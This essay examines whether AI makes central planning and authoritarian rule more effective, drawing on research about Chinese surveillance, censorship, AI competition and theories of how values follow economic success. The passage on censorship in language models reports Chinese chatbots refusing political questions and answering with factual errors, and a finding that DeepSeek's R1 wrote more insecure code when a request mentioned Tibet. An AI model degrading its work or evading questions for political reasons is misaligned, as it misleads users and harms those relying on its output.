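Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask what would happen if AI could do all the cognitive work that people do. Arguments from tacit knowledge and rare cases would then lose most of their force, since they depend on people remaining better than AI at something. The argument from computing time would weaken but not disappear, because the economy would grow more complicated as computers improved. Goldfarb's argument could survive, but only if many people controlled such systems, and the systems' capability would not determine whether they did.

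The argument from discovery holds up better. However good its forecasts, an AI system would sometimes be wrong about what people will want, and independent trials would show where. This is a reason to have several decision-makers with different ideas and their own resources, but not thousands of them, so an economy of five giant firms, each planned by AI from its head office, might be enough. The argument from incentives also still applies wherever people have ideas or skills that a planner can't observe, but it matters less as machines take over their work.

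A planner with enough computing power would still have to choose what to aim for. As Shalizi points out, making more towels eventually means making fewer nappies, and somebody has to decide how many towels a nappy is worth. No dictator has a considered opinion on each of 12 million products. Voters could choose between summaries of rival plans, but officials would still have to fill in the details, and their own values would affect their choices. AI could learn a great deal about what each citizen wants, but when citizens want incompatible things, someone must still decide whose wishes count for more.

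This makes it hard to plan an economy well for the people who live in it. The difficulty is much smaller for a government that mainly wants steel, energy and weapons, because it has already decided to disregard most of its citizens' wishes.

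## Has AI made authoritarian states more effective?

Authoritarian states have used AI most visibly to stay in power. Police forces buy facial recognition software, and messaging apps delete jokes about the leader. But keeping power is only one kind of success. North Korea's ruling family has ruled for almost eighty years, but the country is still poor and has invented little apart from weapons. AI that helps a regime keep power may or may not also help the economy grow or the country's companies innovate.

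### Two predictions from 2018

In July 2018, Nicholas Wright argued in *Foreign Affairs* that AI would give authoritarian countries the first plausible alternative to liberal democracy since the Cold War. He wrote that rulers had previously had to either repress people and stay poor or free them and become rich. The choice was never that strict, since China had already grown quickly for decades without elections. Wright's new claim was that AI would let large, advanced economies permanently combine wealth with tight control.

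He expected censorship to become selective, blocking political discussion while letting commercially useful information circulate. Governments would also combine tax returns, medical records, bank statements and location data to predict who might dissent. People who knew this would start to act like model citizens, and he thought behaving this way would gradually change what they believed. He also expected central planning to improve, citing Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, who thought central authorities with enough information could predict market forces and direct the economy.

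The prediction about censorship has held up well. In September 2025, a microphone picked up Xi Jinping talking about people living to 150. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a user of WeChat, China's main messaging app, who sent a colleague a joke about immortality. The message stayed on his computer, vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague.

Other parts of Wright's forecast have been less accurate. Wright expected China's social credit scheme to give every citizen a single grade for conduct. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) still lists the scheme as an example of mass surveillance by AI, but specialists describe a collection of blacklists and local projects, with no national score. No government has replaced its markets with an AI plan. Wright also expected an economic advantage, but China's official growth rate slowed from about 6.7 per cent in 2018 to 5 per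 cent in 2025, while surveillance expanded. A property slump, an ageing population and trade disputes could explain the slowdown, so it doesn't show that surveillance harms growth.

Wright had said that the model might fail in the long run but could start an ideological contest simply by looking plausible. He also expected established democracies to resist it. In the early 2000s the American government began building a system to combine people's medical, financial and other records, and Congress cut off its funding after journalists and civil liberties groups objected.

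In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) made a more general argument, which resembles Hayek's but reaches a different conclusion. He described democracy and dictatorship as rival ways of processing data. In his account, dictatorships did badly in the twentieth century because nobody could process all the information they centralized. He argued that machine learning reverses this by making centralized information more useful, since it works better with more data. A state that ordered all its citizens to have their DNA sequenced and hand over their medical records would gain an "immense advantage" in medical research over societies that kept such data private.

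UK Biobank, one of the most widely used genetic databases in the world, has since made Britain a counterexample, because its half a million participants all volunteered. Harari's own essay contains another counterexample. Google's AlphaZero program taught itself chess in four hours by playing against itself, then went unbeaten in 100 games against a leading chess program. It used no records of human games. The language models behind most recent progress learned largely from text that companies in any country could collect from the internet. Harari was right that more data about people improves predictions about them, but a database of a billion citizens has mattered less for the leading systems than chips and engineers.

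### Noah Smith's scary theories

The economist Noah Smith raised a similar fear for different reasons in *The Super-Scary Theory of the 21st Century*, a late 2020 post on his blog, Noahpinion. He stressed that he did not believe the theory, though he didn't fully disbelieve it either. According to the theory, social media makes protests much easier to organise, so great powers might stop competing over who has the biggest factories and start competing over who can best survive unrest. If so, the internet would favour countries that control it as tightly as China does, and AI would tighten that control further.

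When Smith republished the post on Noahpinion three years later, he was just as worried. Large protests had broken out in Western cities, while Russia stayed quiet during a badly fought war and China during an economic slowdown.

The evidence for his theory is mixed. In September 2025, Nepal's government blocked social media, and the protests that followed brought down an elected prime minister. But in August 2024, protesters drove out Sheikh Hasina, who ruled Bangladesh increasingly like an autocrat and had shut down the internet to stop them. In China itself, people in many cities protested against Covid lockdowns in November 2022. Police traced some of them through their phones, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Surveillance helped the government punish protesters but didn't prevent the protests, and the Communist Party kept power partly by giving way.

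PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* argues that controlling the digital world has not been enough to control what people do offline, even in China. The Communist Party also relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations, so China's rulers still need a great many people to cooperate.

In 2024 Smith added an economic version of the theory. When information is expensive to gather, markets, elections and free speech are valuable because they encourage people to gather it. When information is cheap, people may waste effort on getting it slightly before others do. Suppose a fire has damaged a company's factory, and the company will announce this tomorrow morning. Ten traders each spend £400,000 on ways to find out tonight, and the fastest earns £5 million by selling shares to people who haven't heard. Together the traders have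 spent £4 million on news that would have been public the next morning. Smith thought elections had become wasteful in a similar way. Advisers tell new members of the US House of Representatives to spend four hours a day raising money, largely to drown out opponents who are doing the same.

The political scientist Henry Farrell replied in *Dictators are plagued by information problems too* that China's officials also compete in tournaments. He draws on a book by his colleague Jeremy Wallace to describe a system in which promotion depended heavily on a few statistics, above all local economic output. Officials falsified figures, blocked embarrassing complaints and fought other provinces over valuable commodities. They also built housing that nobody needed, because construction raised output immediately and their successors would be left with the debts.

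Farrell doesn't claim that China wastes more effort than America, since nobody has done the research. His reply still weakens Smith's theory, which depends on authoritarian states limiting contests that waste effort. Cheap AI could make the waste worse in both systems, by writing campaign advertisements in democracies and flattering reports to superiors in authoritarian states.

### What happened when Chinese police bought facial recognition

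In *AI-tocracy*, the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government suppress unrest, and whether selling it to the government makes companies more innovative. They matched 9,267 reported protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with records of nearly three million government purchases and with the software that 7,837 facial-recognition companies had registered. Public security agencies had signed 28,023 contracts with these companies. A 2018 police contract in the northern province of Heilongjiang required a system that could cover at least 30 million people, nearly the province's whole population.

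Local agencies bought slightly more facial recognition software just before an episode of unrest and much more in the three months after it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. Agencies with more of the software later hired fewer police, and a larger share of the staff they did hire worked at desks.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest. The places with the most protests buy the most software, so a simple comparison might make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people gather in the street but is outside the police's control. In an invented example, weather that favours protest usually brings four extra incidents to a district, but only three where the police have bought a lot of facial recognition. The difference of one incident is an estimate of what the technology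 prevented. In the real data, the link between weather and unrest was also weaker where the police had more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not weaken the link.

The study measures unrest using news reports, which a government that buys surveillance software might also suppress. Beraja and colleagues reply that China has generally not censored reports of local unrest, and that their counts closely match those from Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster. A more serious problem is that the police bought cameras and reorganised their staff at the same time, so these changes may have contributed to the effect attributed to the software. Even so, the study is good evidence that modern surveillance reduces protest in China.

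That doesn't show that AI keeps the party in power. Many local protests are about issues like unpaid wages and don't threaten the national government, and Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI. The savings on police might help growth a little, because people who don't join the police can do other work. Wright put China's internal security budget for 2017 at no less than $196 billion, about 1.6 per cent of the country's output.

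### Did repression make the companies more inventive?

To study innovation, Beraja and colleagues followed companies before and after their first public security contract in a place that had just seen unusual unrest. Two years later, such a company had produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 48.6 per cent. The extra products included software for commercial customers. The company also became three times as likely to start exporting. The researchers found no sign that companies without contracts suffered.

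A likely reason is that a company that trains its software on police video can use what it learns from that data to build a system for shops or banks. In related work, Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that companies developed more commercial software when their government contracts gave them access to more data. They also found that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to buy surveillance AI from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest. Chinese innovation may therefore help other rulers keep power even where it doesn't help their economies.

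The count of new products is a poor measure of their importance, and Beraja and colleagues accept that most were small improvements to existing technology. They compared contracts signed after unrest with similar contracts signed in quiet places, and found that the first kind helped commercial innovation at least as much. This doesn't show how China would compare with a freer China. The political motive did no visible harm, but the benefit seems to come from public money and data, which a democracy can also provide. Beraja and colleagues mention DARPA, the American military research agency whose work led to the internet.

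Repression can also discourage inventors. After Jack Ma publicly criticised China's financial regulators in October 2020, they stopped the share sale of his payments company, Ant Group, and he disappeared from public view for months. Ma, whom Wright had quoted on the promise of planning, became a standard example of how exposed Chinese entrepreneurs are to the state.

*Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) combines both effects in one framework. The state shares surveillance data with companies as a kind of subsidy. The companies use the data to build better AI, which improves the state's surveillance and so produces more data. But creativity falls as state control increases. Suppose, to simplify, that innovation equals data multiplied by creativity, and that data and creativity each equal 1 in a completely free society.

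| State control | Data | Creativity | Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A quarter of the maximum | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| Half | 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Three-quarters | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

With these invented numbers, a moderately repressive state innovates slightly more than a free one, and a highly repressive state innovates much less. The result depends almost entirely on how useful the extra data is. Footage from street cameras is very useful to a company that makes facial recognition, but of little use to one that designs medicines or writes accounting software. *AI-tocracy* studied facial recognition, so its findings come from the technology most likely to favour an authoritarian state.

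### Learning from people who are afraid

Earlier rulers were misinformed because officials exaggerated and citizens hid their views. AI could replace the officials, but it would still have to learn from citizens, who may continue to hide their views.

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that the more a state represses people, the less information its data contains and the worse AI trained on that data performs. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". For example, if people stop writing posts that call the mayor corrupt because such posts disappear, a program trained on the remaining posts will see few examples of real criticism and may not recognise it when it appears.

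He tested the idea on censorship. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) describes how he took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company uses to detect politically sensitive material. He found that self-censorship could make AI trained to censor much less accurate. Its accuracy fell further during crises, when censors need it most, as people began saying what they had kept to themselves.

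Yang also identified a way for censors to get around this problem. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023) points out that autocracies can collect valuable data from democracies, while democracies take in data tainted by repression. A Chinese company could learn to recognize criticism from what Chinese speakers write in Taiwan or Canada. This would help it delete criticism, but it wouldn't tell the government how many people in Wuhan are angry this week or what they need.

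Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that autocrats who rely on machine learning will become more mistaken about reality while feeling better informed. Machine learning can repeat its makers' prejudices in any country. If police arrest many people from one group, software trained on arrest records will send more police to that group's neighbourhoods, where they will make more arrests. The people this harms can protest, sue or vote in a democracy, but in an autocracy they can do so only at great risk, and the officials who could correct the software may share the prejudices it repeats.

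Two examples come from China. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the government built an online system for reporting disease outbreaks. When a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local authorities didn't use it. They punished a doctor who had warned of the illness and kept telling Beijing there were no new cases. Xi's campaign against rural poverty, which he had presented as a triumph of big data, had a similar flaw. Some officials moved poor villagers into city flats to improve the statistics, and the villagers later became poor again.

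Both cases are good evidence that modern information systems fail when officials control what goes into them, but weaker evidence about AI, because people falsified the information. A system that monitored pharmacy sales and hospital car parks might have detected the Wuhan outbreak without anyone reporting it. The argument that authoritarian governments end up with false beliefs is stronger when they need to know what people think, since cameras can't record that directly.

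Bad information harms the population first, then the economy, and only sometimes the ruler. Even a badly misinformed ruler can stay in office, as Mao did for another fifteen years after China's great famine.

### Too many suspects or too few

Even if a government solved the data problem and had a good system for predicting who will protest, it would still have to decide how suspicious someone must look before the police act. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call this the "calibration dilemma" in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. A city of 10 million people might, for example, have 10,000 who are planning to protest.

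| Setting | Planners the system flags | Planners it misses | Other people it flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: flags 90% of planners and 1% of everyone else | 9,000 | 1,000 | 99,900 |
| Lenient: flags 50% of planners and 0.1% of everyone else | 5,000 | 5,000 | 9,990 |

On the strict setting, the police would investigate eleven people with no plans to protest for every one who was planning to. Some of those people, and their families, may turn against the government as a result. On the lenient setting, half of those planning to protest would go unnoticed. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that governments end up alternating between the two, tightening control until it causes a backlash and then abruptly loosening it. They cite China as an example.

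Harari describes a small error of this kind. In October 2017 a Palestinian labourer posted a picture of himself beside a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the caption as "hurt them", and Israeli forces arrested him before they realised the mistake.

Any system that makes errors creates this dilemma, but its severity depends on how many errors the system makes. If better software flagged 99 per cent of the planners and only 0.01 per cent of everyone else, the police would miss 100 planners and wrongly suspect about 1,000 people, which most dictators would accept. A ruler may also care little about mistakes. In Xinjiang, in western China, the authorities used phone-scanning apps and cameras against the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and sent huge numbers of people to camps. The government did not need an accurate system there because it was willing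 to detain people on the slightest suspicion, and few Chinese citizens outside the region objected. It used far less force in the cities that protested in 2022.

### How censorship affects language models

Censorship reaches language models through the text they learn from and through their later training. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared software trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, with software trained on the Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks. The software represented each word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts had similar lists. The two versions associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom, collective action and events in Chinese history. A product built on the Baidu Baike version would inherit the effects of censorship even if its programmer wrote nothing about politics.

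Chatbots also refuse some questions, and *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) links these refusals to how authoritarian states control information. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models and found that the Chinese models refused much more often and made more factual errors when they answered. This may help the Chinese Communist Party keep power. For example, a student who asks a chatbot about the Tiananmen Square killings and gets a polite change of subject may never learn what happened.

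A model that won't discuss Tiananmen can still do economically useful work, such as designing a bridge. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to answer political questions it had avoided, and reported that its mathematics and reasoning were about as good as before. The retraining therefore gave no evidence that censorship had damaged R1's general abilities.

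But that year the security company CrowdStrike found serious security flaws in about 19 per cent of the code it asked the same model, R1, to write. The share rose to about 27 per cent when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although Tibet's politics had nothing to do with the task. CrowdStrike could not establish the cause, and a single model may not be typical. Still, the result suggests that political training can sometimes affect ordinary work, which would slightly harm companies that rely on the model.

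AI could also weaken censorship. *Will AI create permanent dictatorships*, by the political scientist Rory Truex, notes that some people expect chatbots to undermine dictatorships because they are hard to censor. Nobody can check every answer a chatbot might give, the way a newspaper editor can check every article before printing it. China has blocked foreign chatbots and made domestic companies responsible for what theirs produce. This keeps most users away from forbidden answers, though people can run the open models on their own computers and retrain them.

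### Where China stands in AI

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Every model that led Epoch's overall index of capabilities during that time was American. Chinese companies do better among open models, which anyone can download, and make several of the strongest. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months.

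These estimates count against the view that an authoritarian country can't innovate near the frontier. Several other differences between China and the United States affect the seven-month gap, so it can't be attributed to authoritarian rule alone.

Since October 2022 the American government has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that companies use to train AI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on these chips, not a shortage of money. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified, and China about 15 per cent. Without the restrictions, the gap might be much smaller. The restrictions result from rivalry between the two countries and are not evidence of how well either system uses the chips it has.

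Capital matters too. American companies have spent far more on data centres than Chinese companies have. Some of this advantage may come from secure property rights and reliable courts, but some comes from the United States being a rich country whose technology companies already had customers around the world. Comparing only two countries can't show how much each factor contributed.

Following a leader is also easier than leading. Chinese companies can read published research, hire people who trained abroad, and learn from the outputs of American models, which some American companies have accused them of doing without permission. A follower might stay only seven months behind even if its political system would have made it a poor leader. This resembles Yang's point about data, in that an authoritarian country can benefit from existing alongside free ones, so its results don't show how it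 would do without them.

Regime type looks even less decisive when more countries are compared. Britain, France, Canada and Japan are all much freer than China, but none has a domestically owned company whose models match China's best. Ranking countries by political freedom would give the wrong AI ranking for most of them. Market size and the supply of engineers evidently matter a great deal.

China's success in AI is weak evidence for central planning. DeepSeek grew out of a private investment fund and competes with Alibaba, Moonshot and many others for users and staff. The government subsidises the industry and decides what its chatbots may say, but the companies choose their own designs and can fail. Their record fits what China's earlier growth suggested, that competition can work well under one-party rule.

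Good AI models would not guarantee economic growth. Beraja and colleagues compare Chinese facial recognition with Soviet aerospace, another field in which an authoritarian government paid for innovation that strengthened the government itself. Soviet engineers put the first satellite into orbit in 1957, but consumer goods such as shoes were still scarce in Moscow thirty years later.

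## Was the match a coincidence, and should ideals follow the winner?

If AI made centralised control more effective, liberals would have to decide whether to keep their ideals or change them. The right choice depends partly on why liberal ideals and success went together. The match may have been luck, treating people well may make a society stronger, or people may have come to admire liberal institutions because those institutions won.

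### Luck, respect or hindsight

Gat thinks the liberal side won the great wars of the twentieth century largely because the United States was so big. This suggests that the morally better system won by luck, since the country's size had little to do with what makes liberal institutions good. Someone who accepts this account has no reason to expect the better system to keep winning, or to think less of fair trials if it loses.

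Alternatively, respect for people may bring out the knowledge, effort and trust that a society needs. For example, an engineer who doesn't fear his boss is more likely to report a crack.

This connection is real, but it depends on the kind of work. Slavery in the American South was very profitable in 1860, partly because an overseer could weigh the cotton each person had picked. It is much harder to force someone to invent a better plough, because nobody can tell how hard she is trying. So respect is most productive where work depends on judgement that others can't easily check. Cheaper monitoring would reduce the amount of such work, and machines could take over the rest. A real connection can therefore end just as a coincidence can, though we would have a better idea of what might end it.

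If people adopted liberal ideals because liberal societies were succeeding, the match is much less impressive, because their ideals would have matched whichever system won.

### Mr George's donkey

The historian and archaeologist Ian Morris has developed this last explanation furthest. In 1982 he was working on a dig in the Greek village of Assiros when an old man, Mr George, rode past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him, bent under a heavy sack. When a student asked why she wasn't riding, Mr George replied that she didn't have a donkey.

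In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, Morris attributes the difference between Mr George's values and the students' to how societies obtain energy. He finds three broad systems of values over the past 20,000 years. The table adds rough estimates of violent death from a LessWrong review of the book. According to the review, the figures for foragers are especially uncertain.

| Main source of energy | Attitude to hierarchy | Attitude to violence | Chance of a violent death |
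|---|---|---|---|
| Wild plants and animals | Mostly against | Quite tolerant | About 10% |
| Farming | In favour | Less tolerant | About 5% |
| Fossil fuels | Mostly against | Very intolerant | 0.7% today |

In an interview, *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), Morris explained how this might work. Nobody could have run Louis XIV's France like a band of hunters in the Kalahari Desert. Farming societies needed irrigation, roads and a lot of labour, and their harvests were too small to pay wages that would attract free workers. Landowners therefore used force, and people came to believe this was right. Foragers had thought fairness meant treating everyone the same, but farmers thought it meant treating different people differently. Even Aristotle believed that some people were slaves by nature.

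Pitetti (2017) summarises Morris's argument in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*: farming societies that believed in hierarchy were more likely to survive, so over time nearly all of them came to believe in it. After industrialisation, societies did better if they let more people own property, take jobs and vote. Morris says that energy sets the advantages and disadvantages of each choice and that people who choose badly suffer for it, but he doesn't claim that energy dictates values.

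If Morris is right, there will nearly always be a match in the long run, because people will come to approve of whatever works. Any mismatch would last only until their values caught up. He expects us to abandon some of our most cherished values fairly soon, and thinks philosophers who look for one perfect system of values are wasting their time.

### Did slavery end because it stopped paying?

Farming societies resembled one another even when they had little contact, which is good evidence for Morris's theory. The industrial age fits it less well. The Soviet Union burned coal and oil for seventy years under a dictatorship, and Saudi Arabia, whose economy depends on oil, is still a monarchy. Morris acknowledges that fascists and communists had a rival theory of how to run an industrial society, but this means that fossil fuels alone did not determine how industrial societies were run.

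Slavery is a harder case for him. British campaigners turned their country against the slave trade while the trade was still profitable. Parliament banned it in 1807, and the navy then spent decades hunting slave ships. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years. A society that simply adopted whatever values made it richest would hardly have done this.

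Wiblin suggested to Morris that fossil fuels may have changed values by giving people time to think about morality and money to act on their conclusions. Morris replied that this was his own theory, because energy was still the ultimate cause. But the two versions lead to different predictions about AI. If competition shapes values, people will come to admire centralised control once it wins. But if leisure and wealth shape them, a society that AI makes richer might become more attached to freedom, even while a less free rival pulls ahead.

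The anti-slavery campaign supports Wiblin's version, since Britain was rich enough to afford it, but one case isn't enough to choose between Wiblin's view and Morris's. As a broader test, the LessWrong reviewer proposes comparing places that had similar economies but little cultural contact with places that shared ideas but had different economies. If slavery tended to end at the same stage of economic development everywhere, that would favour Morris.

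### Korsgaard's reply

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard responded to Morris in the same book. Her chapter, *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self* (Korsgaard 2015), distinguishes a society's *positive values*, which its members actually hold, from *real moral values*, which they ought to hold. Morris explains how positive values change. But an Egyptian farmer who obeyed Pharaoh believed that he owed him obedience, not that obedience increased the grain harvest. If he had come to see his values as only a device for producing grain, they might have stopped motivating him. Such values are effective only because people believe they are more than a means to an end.

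Korsgaard doesn't object to the idea that values have a human origin. In an earlier contribution to the Tanner Lectures on Human Values, the series in which Morris first presented his theory, she pointed out that showing that people invented something doesn't show that it isn't real. She thinks the important test is whether we would still accept a moral demand after learning where it came from.

Korsgaard's own view of morality starts from what people do when they choose. According to *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, she argues that people who value their own projects must also value the capacity to choose them. If this is right, and others have the same capacity, people have a reason to respect each other that doesn't depend on whether respect makes a society stronger. Several philosophers, including Andrea Sangiovanni and Rae Langton, dispute the argument.

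Korsgaard also suggests a different reading of Morris's history. Perhaps people have a natural but fragile tendency towards real moral values, and the rulers of farming societies distorted it once they had property and power to protect. Science and widespread literacy might now be undoing the damage. This would explain why foragers and modern people both dislike hierarchy. But it doesn't explain why foragers tolerated so much violence, so their values can't simply have been the undistorted ones.

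Morris's theory weakens one argument for liberal values, that so many countries have come to share them. Farming societies accepted hierarchy for thousands of years, but few people now take that as evidence that hierarchy was right. However, an unflattering explanation of why people hold a belief doesn't show that the belief is false.

### If everyone came to approve of Bracken

Suppose Aster copies Bracken's ministry under pressure. Before the change, an observer with liberal values gave Aster 8 out of 10 for moral quality and Bracken 3. Two generations later, the observer's granddaughter gives the old Aster 4 and the ministry 9. By her scores, the winning system is again the morally better one, although the ministry still reads everyone's messages and assigns their jobs.

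Arguably, this would settle the problem, because nobody would feel oppressed. Today's liberals are already in the granddaughter's position. As Morris says, an ordinary Briton of 300 years ago would have been horrified to learn that married women would go out to work and Jews would own property, but few of us think his disapproval counts against the modern world.

But we can't always tell from general approval how it came about. Morris estimates that only 10 to 20 per cent of modern British ancestry comes from the foragers who lived in Britain before farming. He thinks farming spread largely because farmers had more children, so much of the change in values happened because farmers replaced foragers rather than persuading them. We also don't know what most slaves thought of Aristotle's theory. People learn to want less when they have no hope of more, and in a country that punishes criticism,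 many who claim to approve will be lying.

It matters, then, whether people could argue against the new system, whether they knew about the alternatives, and whether they would still approve of it if they knew why they approved. Liberal values do fairly well on these tests, because people have attacked them openly for two centuries. The tests aren't neutral, since they give free speech a special role, and a philosopher in Bracken might prefer to ask whether a doctrine promotes harmony. But any test of values must rely on some values, and this doesn't oblige anyone to adopt the values of the system that won.

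If the granddaughter approves because critics of the ministry went to prison, her approval completes the loss, because nobody is left who knows what Aster gave up. But if people came to approve after decades of free argument, we should take seriously the possibility that they had learned something.

If Morris is right, people will approve of whichever system wins, Aster's or Bracken's, so their future approval doesn't help anyone choose which to support now.

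### Three offers from the ministry

A divergence would also test the reasons people give for liberal institutions. Aster's prudential supporters would already have left, but philosophers have offered reasons that might survive. Imagine that Bracken's ministry offers to run Aster's economy and can reliably raise everyone's income by half. It proposes three contracts:

- Under the planning contract, the ministry directs production, but people still vote, speak freely and choose their jobs.
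- The no-elections contract adds an end to voting but keeps free speech, independent courts and choice of job.
- Under the full-control contract, the ministry also bans criticism and assigns jobs.

None of the four philosophers in the table discussed this exact case, so the answers apply their arguments to it.

| | Planning | No elections | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Stuart Mill | Probably refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
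| John Rawls | Accept, if choice of job is genuine | Refuse | Refuse |
| Amartya Sen | Accept, if voters choose it after open debate and can reverse it | Refuse | Refuse |
| Richard Arneson | Accept | Accept, if the results are more just in the long run | Refuse, unless the gains outweigh very serious harms |

**Mill** based his case for liberty on utility, so he might seem the most likely to accept, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he meant utility in a broad sense that included people's growth as thinking and choosing beings. He thought that if the state ran the railways, banks and large companies, the country would be free only in name, even with a free press and an elected parliament.

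Two years later, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill imagined something close to an AI planner. He wrote that a good despot would need accurate, detailed information about every district. He supposed for the sake of argument that such a ruler existed, and objected that the ruler's subjects would become "a mentally passive people". This prediction about people who never have to decide anything could be wrong. If Aster's citizens used their extra income to study and run their own clubs, Mill would have less reason to refuse. Appealing to people's development is also dangerous when their rulers decide whether they are developed enough. Mill himself thought despotism acceptable for peoples he considered uncivilised, and he worked for the company that ruled much of India.

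**Rawls** gave liberty firmer protection. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know their place in society. He argued that they would put basic liberties, including the vote and free speech, ahead of any gain in income, because each might turn out to be a dissident or belong to an unpopular religion. His basic liberties don't include a right to own factories, so he could accept a good deal of public ownership. He allowed exceptions for societies too poor to make the basic liberties effective, but only as a step towards establishing them.

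The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1973 that some reasonable people might give up certain political rights for a large gain in wealth, which is a serious difficulty for Rawls's claim about what everyone would choose. A large enough gap between the morally better system and the more effective one could also affect Rawls's conclusion, because he accepted that a government may restrict liberty to protect liberty, for example by conscripting soldiers against an invader. If Bracken threatened to conquer Aster, Rawls could allow emergency measures that he would never allow for the sake of income.

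**Sen** distinguished three values of democracy in his 1999 essay *Democracy as a Universal Value*. Taking part in political life is valuable in itself. Democracy is also useful because it makes governments listen, for example when a famine threatens. Its third value is constructive, because people work out through discussion what they need and what they owe one another. His example was the Indian state of Kerala, where the birth rate fell below China's without coercion as people debated the merits of small families.

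A better-informed ministry might replace some of democracy's usefulness in meeting economic needs, but it could not make up for the loss of political participation. It would also have trouble replacing democracy's constructive role, in which public discussion changes what people want. A survey of Kerala's parents before the debate would have recorded a wish for larger families, and a ministry that planned for those wishes would have missed the change that discussion later caused.

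**Arneson**, in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), regards democracy as a tool to be judged entirely by its results. A vote gives a person some power over other people's lives, and he thinks nobody has a right to such power unless granting it leads to better results. He counts results as good only if they are just, so a 50 per cent rise in income would not be enough if the ministry mistreated a minority. He would also have to consider the ministry's future directors, whom nobody could vote out.

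His view is the most exposed to a divergence, though it is consistent, since he never claimed that elections deserve support whatever they produce. Its main difficulty is that citizens disagree about which results are just. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that giving everyone an equal say is a fair way to decide when people disagree about justice itself. If the ministry decides instead, it will be judging its own success.

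### When freedom and welfare separate

All this assumes that liberals agree about which system they prefer. They may agree only because freedom and welfare have often required the same reforms. Abolishing slavery and letting women choose their work made people both freer and better off. People who are free to refuse a deal usually make deals that benefit both sides, and people usually know more about their own lives than officials do.

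Freedom and welfare could diverge at the extremes, and Carlsmith fears that competitiveness and goodness may too. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person in the world is unlikely to be the best player. Similarly, a government that cared only about welfare might drug everyone into permanent contentment, while one that cared only about freedom of contract might let people sell themselves into slavery.

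AI could cause milder conflicts of this kind. Morris remarked to Wiblin that Amazon already knows better than he does which books he wants to read, and wondered whether people might one day do better to let Google run their lives. Suppose 70 per cent of people are content in jobs they choose themselves. If a ministry's choices would satisfy only 60 per cent, concern for welfare and concern for freedom both favour letting people choose. If AI lets the ministry satisfy 95 per cent, the two concerns conflict. Two liberals who had agreed for decades could then disagree about whether Bracken had become the better society.

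The conflict may be smaller than it appears from these numbers, because Aster could offer the same forecast as advice. If people followed the advice nine times in ten and did as well as before the rest of the time, 92.5 per cent would be content. Leaving people free to choose would then lower the share who are content by 2.5 percentage points instead of 25. Advice works less well when hardly anyone wants a necessary job. To get a nurse to work nights in a remote town, Aster has to pay her enough to accept, whereas Bracken can order her to go.

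Engineers can also build technology that makes freedom easier to protect. A phone can encrypt a message in a fraction of a second, and a government without the key has no practical way to read it. But police can threaten the person who holds the key, and encryption also protects criminals.

### Should anyone preserve liberal democracy forever?

Another challenge is that liberal democracy may not be the best system people could have. In *AI & Democracy, and The Importance of Asking the Right Questions*, Arandjelović argues that democracies tend to become oligarchies, in which a few wealthy people shape the opinions of the rest. He also thinks that most voters lack the knowledge to judge complex policies. He points out that nobody proposes a public vote on whether to approve a new drug, and that children can't vote although their lives matter as much as anyone's. Equal moral worth therefore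 doesn't require an equal political role.

He favours a *mixed constitution*, in which voters decide some matters, experts decide others, and randomly chosen citizens perhaps decide the rest. He would keep free speech, a right to education, and referendums through which citizens could suspend the normal government. He rejects letting AI make laws, because political decisions involve value judgements that he thinks nobody can reduce to formal rules.

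Arandjelović's proposal is far from Bracken's system, and existing democracies already contain some of it. Courts, central banks and drug regulators all make decisions without asking voters, though elected politicians can usually replace their members or change their powers. His referendums are meant to provide a similar safeguard, but they would rely on the same voters he considers too poorly informed to govern. It is also unclear who would choose the experts. These problems don't justify dismissing such changes, but they are reasons to try them on a small scale, where people can reverse them.

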